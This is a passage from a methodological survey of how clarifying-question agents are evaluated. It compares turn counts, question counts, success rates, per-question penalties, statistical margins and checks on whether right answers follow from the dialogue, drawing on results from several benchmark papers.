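Some exchanges may not count. In the customer service tasks used by Zhang and colleagues, agents must verify a customer's identity, and these required exchanges don't count as questions. If the agent adds an optional question to the same message, the message counts.

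The definitions above divide by all dialogues, so an abstention counts as a failure and its turns stay in the total. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 cases after 5 turns each, gets 60 of them right, and abstains on the other 20 after 15 turns each. Its success rate is 60% and its mean length is 7 turns. Leaving out the abstentions would change these figures to 75% and 5 turns, making the agent look both more accurate and faster.

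### Several questions in one message

An agent that puts several questions in one message takes fewer turns but doesn't ask fewer questions. In the earlier example, the swimming animal could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. An agent can identify it by asking whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If the agent asks one question at a time and stops when it knows the answer, it needs 1, 2, 3 and 3 questions for the four animals, or 2.25 on average. If it asks all three at once, it always uses three questions but only one turn, so the dialogue is shorter on average when we count turns and longer when we count questions.

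Counting turns would hide the difference between CLARITI's 3 questions and GPT-5's 5.1 in the bug-report study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, because both would count as one turn.

Huang and colleagues varied both the number of turns and the number of questions per turn. In logic puzzles and gene regulation problems, models often obtained more of the facts they needed when they spread the same number of questions over more turns, probably because later questions can build on earlier answers. In school maths problems, by contrast, models that could ask about only one quantity per turn often stopped early and guessed. A test that allows several questions per message should therefore report both the number of turns and the number of questions.

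### Yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions

The format of the questions limits how much an agent can learn in a turn. In Twenty Questions, CA-BED took 12.8 turns with yes/no questions and 8.8 when it could ask multiple-choice questions. This drop doesn't show that it used its questions better, because a question with four options can provide up to 2 bits, while a yes/no question can provide at most 1. If every multiple-choice question had four options, a perfect agent could find one of 111 targets in about 3.5 turns, compared with 6.85 for yes/no questions. CA-BED's dialogues would then be about 2.5 times as long as necessary with multiple-choice questions and 1.9 times with yes/no questions.

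Open questions can make a larger difference. Hutson and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B try to identify everyday objects within 50 turns, without a list of candidates. They report the average number of questions only for the games the model won. Every lost game runs to 50 turns, so we can calculate the mean dialogue length from the identity.

| Questions allowed | Success rate | Mean successful length | Mean dialogue length, calculated |
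|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no only | 32.1% | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| Any | 39.4% | 23.3 | 39.5 |
| Any, but never the same type twice in a row | 80.0% | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Open questions, plus direct guesses | 97.4% | 8.3 | 9.4 |

Allowing the model to ask open questions hardly helped, because only 5.9% of the questions it asked were open. Forcing it to ask them cut the mean length of successful dialogues to a third and the mean length of all dialogues to less than a quarter. The mean for successful dialogues understates the improvement because it leaves out the many 50-turn failures that open questions prevented.

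The last row also shows why we can't compare these lengths with those from a yes/no test. Even an agent that knew the full list of 858 objects would need at least 9.7 yes/no questions on average. Llama needed 9.4 open questions without the list. The answer to "What material is it made of?" narrows the options whatever the object is, while the answer to "Is it metal?" may rule out very little.

The third row allows the same question formats as the second, but the model won twice as many games there, in about half the turns. Left alone, it tended to ask nearly identical questions in a row, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. So question format explains only part of the difference between the second row and the last.

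### Words instead of turns

Turns also vary in length. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) tests a system that asks about details missing from medical records, with questions limited to 20 words and answers to five. Questions about diagnosis codes averaged 15.0 words and questions about medical orders averaged 7.6, while answers were about four words long in both cases. The respondent could therefore have to read almost twice as much in one dialogue as in another with the same number of turns.

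Words and turns don't always change together. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had pairs match pictures of baskets over four rounds. One partner described each basket and the other had to find it. When both partners were people, the numbers of words and turns both fell from round to round. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, the descriptions got shorter by about 37 content words per round but the number of turns hardly changed, so counting only turns would have missed the change in length.

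*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) combines both in a single cost:

cost = α × turns + (1 − α − β) × user's text + β × agent's text.

Each quantity is a fraction of a fixed maximum, and the paper measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights can decide which agent looks better. Suppose one agent uses 30% of the allowed turns but makes the user write 80% of the allowed text, and another uses 60% of the turns and 30% of the text. Without the agent's own text (β = 0), their costs are 0.55 and 0.45 if α is 0.5, but 0.40 and 0.54 if α is 0.8. A single cost is convenient for training an agent, which is how the paper uses it. Separate counts are more useful for a published test because readers can choose their own weights.

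### What the mean hides

Two agents can have very different mean lengths but still fail almost equally often. The table shows AMIGO's results for the largest galleries. Wang and Mahjoubfar report two kinds of right answers separately, and the third column combines them.

| Model | Success rate | Mean successful length | Mean failed length | Mean dialogue length | Used all 20 questions without answering |
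|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6.8% | 6.9 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| Step3-VL-10B | 3.6% | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 36.1% | 7.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.6% | 9.5 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 28.9% |
| Gemma4-12B | 6.9% | 13.9 | 18.0 | 17.7 | 53.7% |

When an agent fails more than 90% of the time, its mean dialogue length mostly describes how it fails. Qwen3-VL's failed dialogues averaged 3.6 turns, and the rules blocked almost half of its questions in them, so it usually guessed after about two answers. Two answers can't single out one dress in a gallery of about 26, however good the questions are. Qwen3.5-397B's failed dialogues averaged nearly 16 turns. To improve, it would need to use its answers better or ask fewer invalid questions, while Qwen3-VL would first need to stop guessing so early.

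Dialogues that end in a right answer can also differ in how they reach it. Wang and Mahjoubfar check whether the replies in a dialogue single out the target, according to the model's own judgement of each photograph. Qwen3-VL's right answers took 9.6 turns when the replies singled out the target and 4.8 when they didn't, so many of its quick successes were probably lucky guesses.

*Less Back-and-Forth* also reports the median, which shows some of what the mean leaves out. Gemma4-12B averaged 17.7 turns, but its median was 20 because more than half of its dialogues used up the budget. The mean also doesn't show how much the length varies between games. Arnould and colleagues give CA-BED's mean length in Twenty Questions as 12.8 ± 0.40, but the 0.40 is a standard error, which describes the uncertainty of the mean. Assuming they calculated it over the 111 games, the standard deviation of the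 individual games is about 4.2 turns, compared with only about 1.4 for Uncertainty of Thoughts.

Models with similar average dialogue lengths can also have very different success rates. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested 13 models on 38 simulated consultations. Most averaged three to five rounds, but the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts ranged from 15.8% to 68.4%. Success had a correlation of 0.07 with the number of rounds and 0.87 with ratings of how targeted and well ordered the questions were.

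### The longest dialogue

An agent whose dialogues are short on average may still need many turns to find some targets. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) measures this with the worst-case length, the largest number of turns that any target requires. It treats Twenty Questions as a game against an opponent who picks the target that will take the agent longest to find.

Their simplest example has three possible targets and three questions, each of which gets a "no" for exactly one target. A "no" therefore identifies the target, and a "yes" leaves two candidates, which a second question separates. If the agent always starts with the same question, two of the targets always take two turns. If it picks its first question at random, every target takes one turn a third of the time and two turns otherwise, or 1.67 on average. Random choice thus lowers the worst-case length, meaning the longest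 average for any target over repeated games, from 2 to 1.67.

Game of Thought applies the same idea to larger sets. Like Uncertainty of Thoughts, it simulates several questions ahead, but it then chooses among the candidate questions at random, with probabilities set to limit how many questions the hardest target takes. The table gives worst-case lengths for GPT-4.1.

| Targets | Ordinary prompting | Uncertainty of Thoughts | Game of Thought |
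|---|---|---|---|
| 136 common items | 13.8 | 11 | 10.2 |
| 25 cat and dog breeds | 7.8 | 9 | 7.4 |
| 100 diseases | 16.8 | 13 | 12.2 |
| 59 car faults | 12.7 | 9 | 7.9 |

On the breeds, Uncertainty of Thoughts had a longer worst case than ordinary prompting. In a test on the diseases with another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, the two planning methods had similar average lengths, but the worst case was 12 turns for Uncertainty of Thoughts and 10.5 for Game of Thought. The averages alone would have given little reason to prefer either method. Halving the remaining candidates with each question would take at most seven questions for 100 diseases, so all these methods have room to improve.

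In medicine, it also matters which diseases take longest to identify. Cui and colleagues therefore ran a version that multiplies the length of each dialogue by the severity of the disease, scored from 1 to 10. With GPT-4.1, the highest product was 110 for Uncertainty of Thoughts and 78.3 for Game of Thought. A disease with a severity of 10 could thus take up to 11 turns to identify with Uncertainty of Thoughts, but at most 7.8 on average with Game of Thought.

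The worst case is easy to define in these experiments because no dialogue fails. The game continues until one candidate remains, and every reply agrees with the way the agent sorted the candidates. Cui and colleagues chose this set-up because, when they tried to reproduce the earlier results with a separate simulated user, sorting errors often eliminated the right target and forced a restart. In a test with failures and a fixed turn limit, the longest dialogue usually equals the limit. The number of turns within which 90% of dialogues end is then more informative, unless more than 10% of them reach the limit. In that case, the share that reach it is the figure to report.

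## Comparing agents on success and length together

*INFOGATHERER* reports success rate and mean dialogue length for five agents. Each agent runs on two language models and answers both legal and medical cases.

| Agent | Law, GPT-5 nano | Law, Qwen3 32B | Medicine, GPT-5 nano | Medicine, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-or-predict | 17.1%, 2.6 turns | 15.4%, 2.2 | 41.6%, 2.1 | 39.2%, 1.8 |
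| MediQ | 27.2%, 9.4 | 25.7%, 8.9 | 59.1%, 10.7 | 56.4%, 9.9 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 32.8%, 4.9 | 60.8%, 5.1 | 63.8%, 7.6 | 59.5%, 8.3 |
| Bayesian variant | 61.3%, 6.2 | 57.9%, 5.7 | 67.5%, 8.3 | 64.2%, 8.0 |
| InfoGatherer | 66.5%, 5.9 | 64.3%, 5.4 | 69.3%, 7.4 | 68.1%, 7.1 |

Ask-or-predict is the prompted model that decides for itself when to answer. InfoGatherer is the paper's own agent. The Bayesian variant differs only in using ordinary probabilities, whereas InfoGatherer can assign belief to a set of hypotheses. InfoGatherer and the Bayesian variant can also consult reference documents, which the other three agents can't, so part of InfoGatherer's lead over those three may come from the documents rather than from better questions.

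### Dominance

One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both success rate and dialogue length, and better on at least one. In medicine with GPT-5 nano, InfoGatherer dominates MediQ because its success rate is 10 points higher and its dialogues are 3.3 turns shorter. Anyone who wants right answers and short dialogues would prefer InfoGatherer, however they weigh the two.

InfoGatherer dominates the other agent in 10 of the table's 16 comparisons, and no agent dominates it. Four of the remaining six comparisons are with ask-or-predict, which always succeeds less often but has shorter dialogues. The other two are with Uncertainty of Thoughts in law. The paper describes InfoGatherer's dialogues in medicine as the shortest, at 7.4 turns, but ask-or-predict's took 2.1.

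An agent can be a poor choice even if nothing in the table dominates it. The table has no row for random guessing, but in law guessing would dominate ask-or-predict, because picking one of the four choices at random would be right 25% of the time without any questions.

A mixture of two strategies can also beat an agent that neither strategy dominates alone. With GPT-5 nano in law, Uncertainty of Thoughts was right 32.8% of the time in an average of 4.9 turns. Using InfoGatherer on a random five-sixths of cases and guessing on the rest would also average 4.9 turns, but would be right about 60% of the time. With Qwen3, a similar mixture would reach 62% against 60.8% for Uncertainty of Thoughts, a difference too small to tell which is better.

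### A price for each question

In medicine, neither InfoGatherer nor ask-or-predict dominates the other. Dividing the success rate by the number of turns is a poor way to choose between them, because it rewards agents for asking almost nothing. An agent that guessed at random among four choices and asked one question in every ten dialogues would succeed 25% of the time and average 0.1 turns. It would score 25 / 0.1 = 250 points per turn, far more than any agent in the table.

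A better method is to set a price per question, in percentage points of success, and subtract the total:

net score = success rate − price × mean dialogue length.

The table applies both methods to the medical cases with GPT-5 nano.

| Agent | Success per turn | Net score, price 3 | Net score, price 5 | Net score, price 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-or-predict | 19.8 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 24.8 |
| MediQ | 5.5 | 27.0 | 5.6 | −26.5 |
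| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 8.4 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 3.0 |
| Bayesian variant | 8.1 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 1.1 |
| InfoGatherer | 9.4 | 47.1 | 32.3 | 10.1 |

Dividing success rate by the number of turns ranks ask-or-predict first, even though that agent gets most cases wrong. If we instead subtract a fixed penalty from the success rate for each turn, the ranking depends on the size of the penalty. InfoGatherer's success rate is 27.7 points higher than ask-or-predict's, but it takes 5.3 more turns, so the two tie when the penalty is 27.7 / 5.3, or about 5.2 points per turn. InfoGatherer asks about 19 more questions for each additional right answer, and it is the better choice if that seems worthwhile.

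The paper doesn't report the no-question floor, which is the share of cases the model gets right from the query alone. At a length penalty of 5.2, InfoGatherer and ask-or-predict both have a net score of about 30.6. If the floor is higher than 30.6%, either InfoGatherer or answering immediately would beat ask-or-predict at every penalty.

In the same paper, InfoGatherer's success rate in medicine rose to 74.6% when it used a reference text written by the language model instead of retrieved documents, but its dialogues also lengthened slightly, to 7.7 turns. The version with the model's own text is better overall if each extra turn is penalized by less than about 18 percentage points of success. In law, the same change lowered the success rate to 64.1% and lengthened the dialogues to 8.2 turns.

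### Where the price comes from

Dialogue researchers faced this choice long before language models. In the 1990s, a comparison of two train timetable systems found that one completed more requests but took about twice as long. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, pointed out that nobody could say which difference mattered more, and proposed letting users decide. In their method, users rate their satisfaction after each dialogue, and a regression finds the weights that best predict the ratings:

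performance = α × N(success) − Σ wᵢ × N(costᵢ).

The costs can include the number of utterances, the time taken and the number of corrections. N converts each measure to the number of standard deviations from its average, so measures in different units can be added.

They illustrate this with invented data for two agents. Agent A has the higher success score (0.83 against 0.66), but its dialogues average 49.5 utterances against 27.8 for agent B. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and utterances that repair misunderstandings a weight of 0.78. Agent B scores higher overall, although the difference is not statistically significant. The formula leaves out the total number of utterances because it rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. A penalty per turn can therefore stand in for something else that annoys users, such as having to correct the agent.

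Walker and colleagues also correct success for chance, using the kappa statistic. With four equally likely choices, kappa is the success rate in percent minus 25, divided by 75. In law with GPT-5 nano, InfoGatherer has a kappa of 0.55, MediQ 0.03 and ask-or-predict −0.11.

Later work often set the trade-off between success and length in advance, because an agent that learns by trial and error needs a score for every dialogue. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, give 20 points for a successful dialogue and subtract one point per turn. One turn therefore counts as much as 5 percentage points of success rate. That is just below the rate at which InfoGatherer and ask-or-predict tie, so InfoGatherer would score slightly higher on this scale, with 6.5 points to 6.2.

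*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) subtracts 0.03 from an agent's score for each question. An agent that asks three questions and then takes an action worth 0.90 ends up with 0.81. The value of an action depends on the patient's condition, so a dangerous mistake can lower the score more than a harmless one. These values determine how much a question must improve the success rate to offset its penalty. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the question must raise the success rate by 3 percentage points. If a wrong answer is worth −1, 1.5 points is enough, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one adds 2 to the score instead of 1.

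Penalizing questions can change which models look good. Ta and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 had reasonable success rates but much lower rewards once questions and other penalties were deducted, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash kept high rewards. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) scores an agent on how much of the needed information it covered, minus a penalty per turn, but notes that this total can't distinguish a good question from a bad one in the same dialogue. For training, it therefore also scores each question separately.

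### Success at every length

If nobody can agree on how much to penalize each question, we can stop the agents after the same number of questions, make each name the most likely candidate, and compare their success rates. The example of two agents with eight candidates shows why it helps to do this at several lengths.

| Questions asked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
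| Halving | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One by one | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

If we tested the agents with a budget of one or seven questions, we would find no difference between them. With three questions, the gap in success rate is 50 points. The table also shows that one agent needs two questions to be right half the time, while the other needs three.

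Choudhury and colleagues draw curves like these by scoring the agent's guess after every turn. But the agent doesn't know it may have to stop early. An agent that plans several questions ahead might choose different questions if it knew it had only five, so the curve may underestimate how well it would do with a real limit of five.

For agents that decide when to stop, we can vary the stopping threshold and plot success against mean length. Arnould and colleagues provide two such points for the softened version of Uncertainty of Thoughts. In the murder mysteries, it solved 33% of cases in an average of 5.3 turns and 41% in 10.0. By choosing between the two thresholds at random for each case, we could reach any point on the straight line between these results, including about 37% at 7.9 turns. CA-BED solved 46% in 7.9 turns, about nine points more at the same length.

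The order reverses in Twenty Questions, where the softened agent found 90.1% of the targets and CA-BED found 82.9%, both in an average of 12.8 turns. The paper describes the softened agent as matching CA-BED here, although it found eight more of the 111 targets.

### Fixed and open asking

Another way to equalise length is to stop the agent from choosing when to finish. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* does this in its tests of assistants that ask about a picture before making it. With fixed asking, the assistant asks exactly one question for each hidden detail. With open asking, it decides when to stop and may ask up to twice as many. Both settings test the questions and how the assistant uses the answers, but open asking also tests whether it stops at the right time.

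With fixed asking and a user who answered everything, training raised the share of hidden details that the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained and untrained versions recovered about the same share (13.6% and 14.8%), so the improvement didn't come from better guessing. With open asking, the trained assistants generally asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with fixed asking. They had learned to ask better questions but still tended to stop too soon.

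The researchers then let 76 people use the trained and untrained assistants and stop answering whenever they liked. People answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained assistant's pictures improved more, so it dominated the untrained assistant on quality and number of questions. It also took less time per picture, 440 seconds against 534. But its dialogues contained more words, 267 against 195, so it doesn't dominate if we measure length in words.

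Comparing only dialogues that happened to have the same number of questions is less reliable than fixing the number in advance. If people stop when they think the assistant knows enough, a two-question dialogue may have been an easy case for one assistant and a frustrating one for the other. When the number is fixed, the length doesn't depend on how the dialogue is going.

### Equal budgets with unequal lengths

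Two agents with the same budget can have dialogues of different lengths. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent called REVOIR on questions with several possible meanings. REVOIR asks only if the expected improvement in its answer outweighs the penalty for asking. Its closest rival, REIGN, works the same way but values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty, even if the answer wouldn't change.

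Both agents have the same word budgets. A message has no penalty up to a set number of words, and beyond that the penalty grows with length. A language model grades the final answer from 0 to 1. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Agent and budget | Questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REIGN, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
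| REVOIR, middle budget | 4.4 | 0.551 |
| REIGN, third-smallest budget | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Choosing from 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |

With the largest budget, REVOIR scored 0.553 in 5.6 questions and REIGN scored 0.536 in 9.1. With its smallest budget, REVOIR matched REIGN's 0.536 using about a fifth as many questions. When both agents asked about two questions, their scores differed by only 0.011. REVOIR's main advantage is therefore that it stops asking when further questions won't improve the answer.

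The agent in the last row scored slightly higher than REVOIR with its largest budget and asked as many questions, but needed far more computation. It generates 20 possible next steps, takes a majority vote on whether to ask or answer, and picks the best option from the winning side. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each question and find that REVOIR does best when the penalty is above 0.008. By the figures in the table, however, answering directly would overtake all the REVOIR settings shown once the penalty exceeds about 0.022, so their advantage is limited to a fairly narrow range of penalties.

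### The smallest possible number of questions

So far, we have compared agents only with each other. For Twenty Questions, we can also calculate the minimum dialogue length needed for a given success rate, which Arnould and colleagues don't do. We have to assume that all 111 targets are equally likely, that every answer is a correct yes or no, and that the agent makes one final guess, which doesn't count as a turn.

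The uncertainty at the start is log₂ 111, or 6.79 bits. An agent with a success rate of 82.9% doesn't need to remove all of it. Uncertainty about whether the agent's answer is right accounts for at most 0.66 bits of what remains. When the answer is wrong, which happens 17.1% of the time, the target is one of the other 110, which adds at most 0.171 × 6.78 = 1.16 bits on average. The agent must therefore have removed at least 6.79 − 0.66 − 1.16 = 4.97 bits. Since a yes/no answer provides at most one bit, this takes at least 4.97 questions on average. This argument is a case of Fano's inequality.

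Perhaps no agent can get quite that low. An agent that halved the candidates in 83% of games and guessed immediately in the rest would average about 5.7 questions at the same success rate, so the true minimum is between 5.0 and 5.7.

| Agent | Success rate | Lower bound | Actual mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Softened, threshold 0.8 | 90.1% | 5.7 | 12.8 |
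| Softened, threshold 1.0 | 89.2% | 5.6 | 19.8 |

CA-BED took about 2.6 times as many turns as the lower bound, mostly because it is cautious and weakens the effect of every answer. Even if every question split the weight as evenly as possible and every answer fitted the target, the target would take about 11 questions to reach the 80% threshold, so the extra turns don't show that most of the questions were bad. Some of the caution is useful, because the simulated user makes mistakes and some questions have no clear answer, and the lower bound doesn't allow for either.

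### Margins of error

Small differences in either figure may be due to chance. For a success rate p measured on n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). InfoGatherer's 66.5% on 211 legal cases has a margin of about 6 points. For the 1,273 medical cases, the margin is about 2.5 points.

The margin for a difference between two agents is larger, because both rates are uncertain. In law with GPT-5 nano, InfoGatherer leads its Bayesian variant by 5.2 points, with a margin of about 9 if we treat the two results as independent. In medicine, the lead is 1.8 points with a margin of 3.6. InfoGatherer leads the variant with both models and in both subjects, which is some evidence that assigning belief to sets helps. However, only the 3.9-point lead in medicine with Qwen3 exceeds its margin, and only slightly. The leads over MediQ are far too large to be due to chance.

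The paper's legal results also don't correspond to whole numbers of cases. The reported rate is 66.5%, but 140 correct out of 211 would be 66.4% and 141 would be 66.8%. The figures may be averages over several runs. Averaging would reduce the effect of randomness in the agent's behaviour, but the results would still come from only 211 cases, and a different set could be easier or harder.

Because both agents answer the same cases, a paired test can be more precise. It uses only the cases where one agent succeeds and the other fails. Suppose one agent gets 11 more legal cases right than another, which is about the gap between InfoGatherer and its Bayesian variant. If they disagree on 21 cases, split 16 to 5, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they disagree on 81 cases, split 46 to 35, it would occur about 27% of the time. We can't tell which split is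 closer to the real one without the results for each case.

Mean length needs an interval as well. *INFOGATHERER* doesn't report how much its dialogues vary in length, but CA-BED's lengths have a standard deviation of about 4 turns. With similar variation, the margin of error for a difference between two agents would be about 0.8 turns in law and 0.3 in medicine. InfoGatherer's 0.3-turn advantage over its Bayesian variant in law could then easily be due to chance, but its 0.9-turn advantage in medicine with GPT-5 nano would be unlikely to be.

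Success and length often vary together, since hard cases tend to take longer and fail more often. A method called the bootstrap takes this into account:

1. For each case, record whether each agent succeeded and how many turns it took.
2. Draw a new set of the same size at random from these cases, allowing repeats and keeping both agents' results for a case together.
3. Calculate the differences in success rate, mean length and net score.
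4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each difference.

Resampling has to keep related cases together too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use 10,000 bootstrap samples, but their 380 test cases come from only 200 questions, each with one or more intended meanings. If one question is unusually hard, all its cases may be hard, so it is safer to resample whole questions. In the picture study, each person completed six rounds, so the researchers grouped the results by participant.

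The per-turn penalty at which two agents tie is also uncertain. In medicine, InfoGatherer leads ask-or-predict by 27.7 ± 3.7 points, so the two tie at a penalty somewhere between about 4.5 and 5.9 points per turn. The 2017 benchmark's 5-point penalty falls within that range, so we can't tell from these data which agent is better at that penalty.

### Worse than guessing

Ask-or-predict scored 17.1% in law, and 15.4% with Qwen3. An agent that guessed at random would get about 25% on average, and would score as low as 17.1% in only about one test in 200, so a lack of legal knowledge doesn't explain such low scores.

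Because the dialogues averaged 2.6 turns, at most 17% of them can have reached the 15-turn limit without an answer. Even if that many did, only about 21% of the answers in the other dialogues would have been right.

The wrong choices are probably part of the reason. Exam writers design them to attract people who overlook a fact, and the test removes facts from the question. A model that answers after two or three questions may keep choosing the answer that would be right if nothing important were missing. Faulty cases, such as ones without the right answer among the choices, could also contribute, but InfoGatherer's 66.5% means at most about a third of cases can be unanswerable.

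If the model did badly only without the hidden facts, the wrong choices would be the likely cause. If it also did badly with all of them, a problem with the cases or the scoring would be more likely. Without floor and ceiling scores to settle this, random guessing is a fairer baseline than ask-or-predict, and using it reduces InfoGatherer's lead in law from 49 points to about 42.

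## What the two numbers leave out

A success rate counts a lucky guess the same as an answer that follows from the dialogue. Subtracting the rate expected from random guessing corrects the average, but it doesn't show which right answers were lucky.

### Right answers without support

AMIGO, the dress-guessing test, checks every right answer against the dialogue that led to it. Wang and Mahjoubfar do this in four steps:

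1. Show the tested model each dress in the gallery separately and put every valid question from the dialogue to it again, in three wordings.
2. Eliminate a dress if the model gives the same answer to all three wordings and that answer contradicts the simulated user's reply.
3. Give each remaining dress up to one point per question, depending on how consistently the model's answers match the reply.
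4. Count the right answer as supported only if the target has the highest score, with no ties.

Suppose the user has said that the dress has a wrap front. If the model answers yes to all three wordings of that question for the target, the target gets a full point. A similar dress that gets only two yeses scores two thirds of a point. If both dresses get three yeses and no other question separates them, they tie, and a right answer would count as unsupported.

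The table gives the results, in per cent, for galleries where every other dress shares at least 60% of the target's labelled features. A random guess would be right 9.9% of the time.

| Model | Right | Right and supported | Right but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 38.3 | 18.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| Step3-VL-10B | 14.2 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 13.1 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
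| Gemma4-12B | 9.1 | 5.7 | 3.4 |

More than half of Gemma4-31B's right answers had no support. Step3-VL-10B gave more right answers than Qwen3.5-397B but fewer supported ones, although with 770 galleries both differences could be due to chance.

Many of the unsupported right answers were probably informed guesses, although the paper calls them random. Gemma4-31B was right in 24% of the dialogues that remain after excluding its supported successes, more than twice the rate of random guessing. A model that has narrowed the gallery to four dresses, for example, will guess right a quarter of the time. Luck probably played a larger part in the smallest galleries, where the equivalent figure is 17%, compared with 14.5% for random guessing.

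The check tests whether the answer follows from the tested model's own judgments of the dress photographs, which may be wrong. A model that judges single photographs erratically can fail the check even after asking excellent questions, so differences in supported success partly reflect how well the models judge photographs. The check also treats the simulated user's replies as true, though a fashion expert disagreed with about 5% of them.

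In their database study, Li and colleagues use a more direct check that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Each request comes with a list of ambiguities that only the user can resolve, and the researchers record whether the agent asked about each one. The table compares percentages for three methods on two sets of requests.

| Requests | Method | Right | Right, asked about everything | Right, left something open | Wrong, left something open |
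|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | Agent decides when to stop | 74.3 | 33.9 | 40.4 | 17.0 |
| 171 | Required question list | 81.3 | 49.1 | 32.2 | 8.2 |
| 225 | Agent reviews its own query | 70.7 | 33.8 | 36.9 | 18.7 |
| 225 | Required question list | 67.1 | 48.0 | 19.1 | 8.4 |

On the larger set, the agent that reviews its own query has the higher success rate, by 3.6 points. But the agent with the required question list, which can't submit a query until it has asked or dropped each planned question, leads by 14.2 points on answers for which the agent asked about everything.

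But leaving something open did less harm than these figures might suggest. The agent that decided for itself was right in 70% of the dialogues in which it left something open and in 80% of those in which it asked about everything. Part of that difference may come from the requests, since those with more ambiguities are probably harder and also more likely to have one left open. The agent's assumptions seem to have been sensible defaults that were right most of the time.

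Default assumptions fail when a user means something unusual. A stricter test would have two simulated users make the same request but mean different things by it. An agent that assumes the usual meaning without asking would get one case wrong.

### Gathering the facts and drawing the conclusion

In 8.7% of the 171 tasks, the agent that decided for itself asked about every ambiguity and still got the answer wrong. Li and colleagues had kept only tasks that the agent could solve when given all the clarifications in advance, so these failures probably came from the replies or from how the agent used them.

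In Arnould and colleagues' detective cases, an agent questions five suspects to find a murderer. To separate gathering facts from using them, the researchers also gave the finished dialogues to a second model. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked the questions, and its reasoning version read the transcripts.

| Agent | Its own success rate | Second model, same dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 27.6% | 94.9% |
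| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 29.0% | 36.0% |
| CA-BED | 46.0% | 43.0% |

CA-BED has the best success rate, but the second model did more than twice as well with the dialogues from ordinary prompting as with CA-BED's. Arnould and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the prompted agent makes direct guesses, which reveal the answer when confirmed, while CA-BED mostly asks about attributes.

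This explanation has two problems. First, the prompted agent saw the same confirmations. If those revealed the answer, the agent only had to repeat the name, yet it did little better than the 20% expected from picking a suspect at random. Second, CA-BED also asked about attributes in Twenty Questions, and the second model found 85.6% of the targets from those dialogues, so missing confirmations can't be the whole reason for the 43.0%.

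The question format may matter more. CA-BED could ask only yes/no questions, while no such limit appears in the description of ordinary prompting. A suspect who explains where they were at nine o'clock reveals much more than one who answers yes or no. A reasoning model might then notice contradictions that the agent missed, which would explain both the low success rate and the informative dialogues.

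The second model scored almost the same with ordinary prompting's dialogues in both tests, 94.9% and 94.6%, although the agent itself did twice as well in Twenty Questions as in the other test. This could also be because the answer leaked into the saved dialogues, for example in the reply to a wrong final guess. The paper contains no direct evidence of a leak, but it would be easy to check for one.

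One could test the paper's explanation by removing all direct guesses and their replies from the dialogues, then running the second model again. If the 94.9% fell sharply, the confirmations were responsible. Limiting both agents to yes/no questions would test the effect of format. Until someone runs these tests, the result is weak evidence that ordinary prompting gathers better information.

Arnould and colleagues also check whether the murderer is among the agent's three most likely suspects. This was true in 90.0% of cases for CA-BED, compared with 60% for a random ranking of the five suspects. For Uncertainty of Thoughts it was true in 29.0%, the same as its success rate, because an agent that eliminates suspects has no second or third choice left. This measure is useful only for comparing agents that rank their candidates.

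### Whether the questions were good

In *Claw-Eval*, the rated precision of a model's questions explained 76% of the variance in success across 13 models (r = 0.87), while the number of rounds explained almost none.

Each consultation has a fixed list of facts the agent needs. For advice on repaying a mortgage early, these are the outstanding principal, the interest rate, the repayment scheme and the number of instalments paid. Claude Opus 4.6, which also plays the user, gives one score for how well the questions cover the list and another for how logically they follow each other. Precision is the average of the two scores. People scored 100 items from these consultations and gave the same score as the model on 94.

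The correlation is partly built in, because both scores can also count towards success. In a printed example about a statistics problem, they make up 28% of the task score. The agent got 0.55 for coverage and 0.88 for order, and passed with a total of 0.82, above the pass mark of 0.75. If both scores had been 0.40 and the final advice the same, the agent would have failed with a total of 0.72.

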